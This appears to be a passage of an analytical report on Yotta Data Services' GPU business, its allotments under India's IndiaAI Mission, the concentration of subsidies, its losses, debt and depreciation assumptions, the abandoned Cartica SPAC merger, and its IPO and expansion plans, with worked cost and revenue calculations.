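The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), it said the aid was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. Sarvam said Token Factory ran on GPUs bought with private money. If so, the subsidised H100s were not serving Chinese models. The subsidy could still have helped indirectly by freeing up money Sarvam would otherwise have spent on training.

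### Who else gets Yotta's GPUs

Soket AI Labs has the second-largest allotment that can be traced to Yotta. Its founder, Abhishek Upparwal, said Yotta had provided 1,536 H100s under the Mission for an open-source model called Project EKΛ. Together with Sarvam's 4,096, that makes 5,632, or 97% of the 5,832 H100s in Yotta's contract. The two allotments may not have run at the same time, so more than 200 may have been available to everyone else. Still, the size of these allotments suggests that Yotta's income from the Mission depends heavily on a few large, temporary training jobs.

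BharatGen, a national project to build models for Indian languages, also used Yotta's H100s under the Mission. BharatGen's principal investigator, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, said the chips helped train its PARAM-1 and PARAM-2 models. Ramakrishnan didn't say how many chips BharatGen used and mentioned Shakti Cloud as one of several platforms, so Yotta may have supplied only part of the computing.

BHASHINI, the government's language service, uses Shakti Cloud to run its speech and translation models for millions of people. The rest of its software runs on Yntraa, Yotta's general cloud. BHASHINI's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, did not mention the IndiaAI Mission, so BHASHINI may pay Yotta from another budget. The software company Zoho and the medical AI firm Qure.ai appear on the same page, also without mention of the Mission.

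The government chose Sarvam, Soket, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai to build foundation models, but Yotta's March 2026 list of users doesn't include Gnani.ai or Gan.ai. IndiaAI's public register of allotments, *Number of Our Users*, has a column for the supplier, so it is a better guide than company announcements to which company supplied each user.

### A few large winners

Model builders have received most of the programme's subsidies as well as most of Yotta's H100s. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Foundation-model builders accounted for only 16 of the approvals but 83% of the ₹12.75 billion in subsidies. Public bodies got 12.5% and researchers and students got 0.8%, leaving about 4% for all other users, including startups that build applications.

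Some concentration is inevitable, because a company can't train a large model on a handful of GPUs. The ThePrint analysis also found researchers who had received a subsidy of ₹18. The subsidy is normally a percentage of the bill, so these were probably trial requests for less than an hour. The 0.8% is more worrying. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, and that the Mission does not require recipients to share the models or data they produce. If few researchers get through the application process and those who do keep their results private, the public gets less for its money.

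Most of these subsidies have been committed but not paid. In February 2026, Takshashila described over ₹1,100 crore as "disbursed", but its budget table shows at most about ₹819 crore for the Mission, for all purposes, in the two years to March 2026. The ₹1,100 crore must therefore be mostly or entirely the value of approved allotments.

### How much of the programme's capacity is in use?

Much of the Mission's GPU capacity seems to be idle. According to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, the Mission had allotted 4,423 GPUs by mid-2025, about 26% of the 17,300 installed and 13% of the 34,333 approved. Sarvam had 4,096 of them, and all other recipients shared the remaining 327.

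The official figure for August 2026, which looks even worse, is probably a mistake. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report, says the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. 38,000 GPUs could deliver that in ten days, and Sarvam's six months alone would come to about 17.6 million hours. The ₹12.75 billion of subsidies would also work out to about ₹1,370 an hour, ten times the full hourly price of an H100.

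If someone confused lakhs with millions and the true figure is 93.18 million hours, the subsidy works out to a plausible ₹137 an hour. In that case:

93.18 million GPU-hours ÷ (38,000 GPUs × 24 hours) ≈ 102 days

That is about a fifth of the 17 months from March 2025 to early August 2026. The share would be higher counting only installed GPUs, and lower excluding approved but unused hours. The figure covers only work for the Mission, and suppliers can rent the same chips to other customers.

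"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an official told Business Standard in October 2026. Suppliers had asked to sell the capacity abroad at commercial prices, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

Two weeks later, however, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both can be true, because a startup may need a few modern GPUs next week to serve its customers, while the Mission works through a committee that meets monthly, offers a limited choice of chips and leaves the startup to pay the other 60% of the cost. Adding thousands more chips would do little for such a startup unless the Mission also made them easier to get. Startup executives, researchers and infrastructure providers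 who spoke to Business Standard (2026) suggested that subsidised computing would help, but was unlikely to be enough for India to catch up in AI.

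## Who pays for the GPUs, and does the business earn its costs?

Lenders and the Hiranandani family have financed most of Yotta's GPUs, and the business has lost money in every year with published accounts. In the year to March 2025 (FY25), Yotta's parent, Nidar, had revenue of $95.1 million and lost $67.3 million. It lost about $53 million in each of the previous two years.

GPU rental and other AI services brought in only about $18 million of the FY25 revenue. Business customers paid $48.5 million for data-centre space, general cloud and managed services, and the large cloud companies paid $18.9 million for space. Nidar earned $24.1 million before interest, tax and depreciation (the yearly share of what its buildings and equipment cost). Its finance costs were $60.5 million, so it would have made a loss even without depreciation. Nidar's headline earnings figure, $31.0 million, is higher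 mainly because it includes interest income.

### The forecasts

In October 2025 Nidar told investors to expect a larger loss in FY26 and then a profit in FY27:

| $ million | FY25, actual | FY26, forecast | FY27, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 95.1 | 206.1 | 495.4 |
| Revenue from AI services | 18.1 | 121.4 | 373.6 |
| Depreciation | 37.3 | 100.8 | 164.5 |
| Net interest | 53.3 | 97.8 | 123.4 |
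| Profit or loss | −67.3 | −92.4 | +42.5 |

Yotta does not appear to have published FY26 results to compare with these. Gupta said in September 2026 that the year's books were closed, according to Business Standard's *Yotta Data Services likely to file draft IPO papers* (2026). But he declined to disclose revenue to Reuters, according to *India’s Yotta targets Jan-March 2027 IPO, seeks up to $1.5 billion* (Abhirami G and Sai Ishwarbharath B, 2026).

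The company's record is a reason for caution. Its FY25 revenue was 39% below an earlier forecast of $156 million, which is given in IPO Central's *Hiranandani Group’s Yotta Data Services eyes FY27 IPO*.

Yotta also started FY27 behind forecast. Nidar assumed that 8,192 B200s would be running by the end of March 2026. At $3.30 an hour around the clock, they would earn about $237 million a year, close to two thirds of the forecast for AI services. At least 5,120 of them were due to arrive up to four months late, and a four-month delay would cost Yotta about $49 million in revenue. But the forecast predates the B300 cluster, which could make up some of the shortfall if it starts earning before March 2027.

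Nidar also advertised a "pipeline" of possible new business worth $727 million a year. Of this, $713 million was in preliminary discussions, which Nidar gave at most a 25% chance of success.

### More than a billion dollars of debt

Nidar owed about $1.03 billion in September 2025, plus $300 million that its majority shareholder had lent it. The shareholder loan has no collateral and no repayment date, so it is safer for the company than a bank loan. Yotta's chairman is a director of that shareholder, so the loan is in effect more family backing.

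Nidar gave investors a much lower figure for net debt, which is debt minus cash:

$1,026 million + $300 million − $497 million = $829 million

But the $497 million included $467 million that Nidar hoped to get from a merger and share sale that had not closed. Without that money:

$1,026 million + $300 million − $30 million = $1,296 million

The deal never closed, so about $1.3 billion is the better figure. That is more than 50 times what Nidar earned in FY25 before interest, tax and depreciation. The ratio would fall to about 3.5 if Nidar met its FY27 forecast and borrowed nothing more, but it planned to borrow much more.

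The Hiranandani family has guaranteed some of the loans, so lenders can turn to the family if Nidar doesn't pay. This probably helped Yotta borrow more than its earnings could support. But Nidar was considering a promise to repay the family for any such losses, which would pass the cost back to the company and its new shareholders.

Even with these guarantees, Nidar was about $326 million short of its planned FY26 spending without the merger. It planned to spend $989 million on buildings and equipment that year, including $816 million on AI, and said it had secured $663 million from existing lenders. The merger would have covered the shortfall, so its failure may help explain why the B200s were late.

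### What one H100 earns

At the IndiaAI Mission's price of about $1.60 an hour, an H100 that customers rent for every hour of the year earns:

$1.60 × 8,760 hours = $14,016

At Nidar's budget price of $47,250 for the chip, rent would cover the purchase in about 3.4 years of full use. At 43% use, the level in Nidar's December 2024 filing, rent brings in about $6,027 a year, and covering the purchase would take almost eight years. These estimates leave out networking, storage, power, staff and interest. Including the surrounding infrastructure raises the cost to about $62,500 per chip, which would take four and a half years of full use to recover.

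Whether the chip makes a profit depends heavily on how long it lasts. Nidar assumes 11 years. Straight-line depreciation divides the purchase price equally over the chip's life:

| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Left over at full use | Left over at 43% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | $4,295 | $9,721 | $1,732 |
| 6 years | $7,875 | $6,141 | −$1,848 |
| 5 years | $9,450 | $4,566 | −$3,423 |

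Power and interest add about another $6,000 per GPU in the first year. Nidar's forecast works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2,200 a year. (Nidar wrote "$102.2 / KWh", but must have meant megawatt-hours.) Nidar also assumed it could borrow about 80% of the cost of its assets, and its forecasts imply an interest rate of roughly 10%, so the first year's interest would be about $3,800.

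At full use, that leaves a first-year profit of about $3,700 with an 11-year life, about $100 with a six-year life, and a loss of about $1,450 with a five-year life. These figures exclude staff, networking and storage costs. Interest falls as Yotta repays the loan, but the rent may fall too.

### How long does a GPU last?

The case for 11 years is that a chip can stay useful long after it stops being the fastest. An old H100 can't compete for the largest training jobs, but it can still run smaller models for users, and a shortage of new chips makes old ones more valuable. However, NVIDIA only began shipping H100s in late 2022, so none has yet run for five years, let alone 11. Elsewhere in the same presentation, Nidar gives NVIDIA's GPUs a useful life of 8 to 10 years, and it allows only six for its ordinary servers.

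The case for five or six years rests on falling prices. Yotta's H100 prices fell by about 18% a year between April 2024 and October 2025. If that continued, a fully used H100 would earn about $54,000 in its first six years. It would earn only $15,000 in the next five, and most of that would go on electricity. In the eleventh year, the rent would no longer cover the power bill. The trend is uncertain because it is based on two prices from one company, and the chip shortage of 2026 may have slowed or reversed the fall. But newer chips do far more work for each unit of electricity, so a data centre with limited power will eventually have reason to replace its old ones.

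Six years therefore seems a more prudent depreciation period than 11. At Nidar's budget prices, 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s cost about $932 million. Depreciating them over six years instead of 11 raises the annual charge from $85 million to $155 million. That increase would turn Nidar's forecast FY27 profit of $42.5 million into a loss of about $28 million.

### Contracts that assume every hour

Nidar told investors that its two IndiaAI contracts and a private order for H200s had an "annual revenue potential" of $358.025 million. It reached that figure by billing every GPU for every hour of the year:

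5,832 H100s × $1.60 × 8,760 hours = $81.7 million

8,192 B200s × $3.30 × 8,760 hours = $236.8 million

2,048 H200s × $2.20 × 8,760 hours = $39.5 million

Total = $358.0 million

The $358 million total assumes 100% use, with no allowance for repairs, gaps between customers or late installation. At 90% use it would be $322 million, and at 43%, $154 million. IndiaAI accounts for 89% of the total, and the Mission normally pays only for approved hours, so $358 million is an upper limit on revenue. Nidar warned that customers could cancel, delay or fail to pay for orders.

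### The merger with Cartica

Nidar first tried to raise money from public investors through a merger with Cartica Acquisition Corp, a listed shell company (SPAC). The merger would have put Nidar on the Nasdaq without an ordinary share offering. In June 2024, the two companies agreed on terms that valued Nidar's shares at about $2.75 billion before the deal, according to *MoFo Advises Cartica Acquisition Corp on $2.75 Billion Business Combination Agreement*, a notice from Cartica's law firm, Morrison Foerster.

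A SPAC normally brings cash it has already raised from shareholders, who can ask for their money back. Most of Cartica's shareholders had done so before the agreement. SPACInsider's *Cartica Acquisition Corp* records that they redeemed 18.8 million shares in July 2023 and almost 2 million more in April 2024. By October 2025, Nidar expected $15 million from Cartica's fund, less than a third of the $48 million it expected to pay in fees.

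Nearly all the new money was supposed to come from a separate sale of shares to private investors, which Nidar estimated at $500 million. In November 2025, Yotta still listed not getting enough commitments from investors as one of the risks to the deal.

The US paperwork took effect on 5 November 2025, and Cartica's shareholders were due to vote on 28 November. Cartica postponed the vote to 4 December to give them more information about recent events, according to Fintool, a site that summarises company filings. Cartica had to complete a merger by 7 January 2026 or get another extension. Mint's *Yotta plans India IPO first in search for scale, valuations* (2026) reported that Yotta had dropped the plan by 29 January.

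Gupta called this a strategic decision. In Outlook Business' *Yotta Drops Merger Plan with Cartica*, he said that Yotta had all the regulatory approvals it needed, but it made sense to list first in India, where its assets and customers were. Indian investors were also becoming more interested in data-centre companies. But Yotta's assets had been in India all along, so this doesn't explain why it changed course so soon after getting the last approval. Trouble finding the $500 million before the deadline seems at least as likely a reason, although neither company has confirmed it.

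### The plan to list in Mumbai

Yotta then sought private funding before an initial public offering (IPO) in India. At first it reportedly wanted $500 million to $600 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Outlook Business' *Yotta Data Services Plans to Raise $500Mn Capital Ahead of India Listing* reported that a draft prospectus was expected within weeks.

It raised much less. In July 2026, Gupta told Entrepreneur India, in *‘We Continue to Evaluate Interest from Institutional Investors’* (2026), that Yotta had raised about $150 million from non-institutional investors at a valuation of around $3.8 billion. He later put the valuation at 370 billion rupees, or $3.9 billion. The investors were wealthy individuals and family offices. All the money went to the company because the existing owners sold no shares. It would cover less than half of the FY26 funding gap.

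The planned IPO grew anyway. Outlook Business' *Yotta eyes IPO very soon* put the offering at up to $900 million and the target valuation at up to $6 billion. By September, Yotta aimed to raise up to $1.5 billion and list between January and March 2027. Gupta told Abhirami G and Sai Ishwarbharath B that Yotta would use the money to repay debt, buy GPUs and expand its sovereign cloud. He also said the offering might be smaller because private investors were supplying much of the money Yotta needed. About five private-equity firms were expected to take part, but he would not say how much Yotta had raised.

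Gupta planned to file the draft prospectus in October, with accounts up to the end of September. There is no confirmation that Yotta did so. The filing should contain results for FY26 and the first half of FY27, and would show how much of the $1.3 billion of debt remains.

### Who bears the risk

Yotta can shift part of the risk of owning GPUs to others in several ways. The simplest is a take-or-pay contract, under which a customer pays for its reserved chips whether or not it uses them. The customer bears the risk of weak demand, and a lender can count on the income as long as the customer stays solvent. Yotta still has to install the chips on time and keep them working.

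NVIDIA's rental of about half the B300 cluster may work this way. Yotta valued the four-year deal at over $1 billion, but did not say whether NVIDIA must pay for unused capacity. If NVIDIA takes 10,368 GPUs, $1 billion comes to about $2.75 per GPU-hour. That is less than the $3.30 in the IndiaAI contract for older B200s, probably because NVIDIA is renting so many chips for so long.

The deal protects Yotta's revenue better than its profit. Yotta put the cost of the whole cluster at over $2 billion, so NVIDIA's half costs about $1 billion, and four years of NVIDIA's rent would roughly repay that. Yotta would still have to pay for power, staff and interest, so to make much money it would need to find good customers for four-year-old chips. That depends partly on how long the chips last. NVIDIA makes the chips and is also their largest known customer, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand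 than a similar contract with an unrelated company.

Another method is to let an investor buy the chips. In October 2025 Nidar described an 80/20 revenue split with an outside investor for 16,384 B200s. One page of the presentation gives the split as "between Yotta and third-party investor", which suggests that Yotta gets 80%. A chart elsewhere in it lists a "20% Share" as Yotta's possible extra revenue. The sums favour 20% for Yotta:

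16,384 × $3.30 × 8,760 hours ≈ $474 million a year

16,384 × $66,500 ≈ $1.09 billion to buy the chips

If customers used the chips constantly, an investor who paid for all of them and received 20% of the revenue would get $95 million a year and take more than 11 years to recover the money. With 80% of the revenue, it would take about three years.

By September 2026 Yotta was exploring a similar arrangement, in which partners would buy GPUs through separate companies, share the revenue and hand the chips over to Yotta after four or five years. Yotta could grow with less debt this way, but it would give up much of the income and own the chips only after their best years.

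Gorilla Technology also takes on some of the risk. Under its deal with Supermicro, it is responsible for obtaining equipment that Yotta will run. If Yotta pays only as the chips earn money, Gorilla and its lenders could lose heavily from delays or weak demand. If Yotta has to pay on delivery, Gorilla's role mostly postpones Yotta's payment. Gorilla and Yotta have not made clear how they divide the cost.

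### Can Yotta afford 95,000 more GPUs?

In August 2026 Gupta told Business Standard that Yotta was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 Blackwell GB300s. He estimated that the Vera Rubin chips would cost about $7.5 billion with networking, plus $750 million for data-centre construction. Business Standard described the order the same way in September, and Yotta does not appear to have announced a signed order since.

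Gupta did not give a price for the GB300s. If they cost about as much per chip as the B300 cluster, roughly $96,000, they would add $4.3 billion and bring the total to about $12.6 billion. Even at the $6 billion valuation Yotta was hoping for, its shares would be worth less than half that total.

The company also told Business Standard that it would give up no more than 25% of its shares across its fundraising and IPO. At a $6 billion valuation, that limits the new money to about $1.5 billion, and Yotta wants to spend part of it on repaying debt. If lenders financed 80% of the purchase, as Nidar assumed for its earlier projects, Yotta would need about $2.5 billion of its own money and $10 billion in loans. At a 10% interest rate, those loans would cost about $1 billion a year in interest, twice the total revenue Nidar forecast for FY27.

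So Yotta can't afford the order by itself. It could go ahead if partners owned most of the chips, or if customers signed long contracts that lenders would accept as security. It could also buy fewer chips at first.

Yotta has little time for any of this. Gupta expected the Vera Rubin chips to arrive between March and June 2027, starting just as the IPO is supposed to finish. The GB300s may have to arrive sooner, because in July he predicted about 85,000 GPUs by the end of March 2027. Even if Yotta had finished every earlier project, it would have needed nearly all of the 45,000 GB300s to reach that total.
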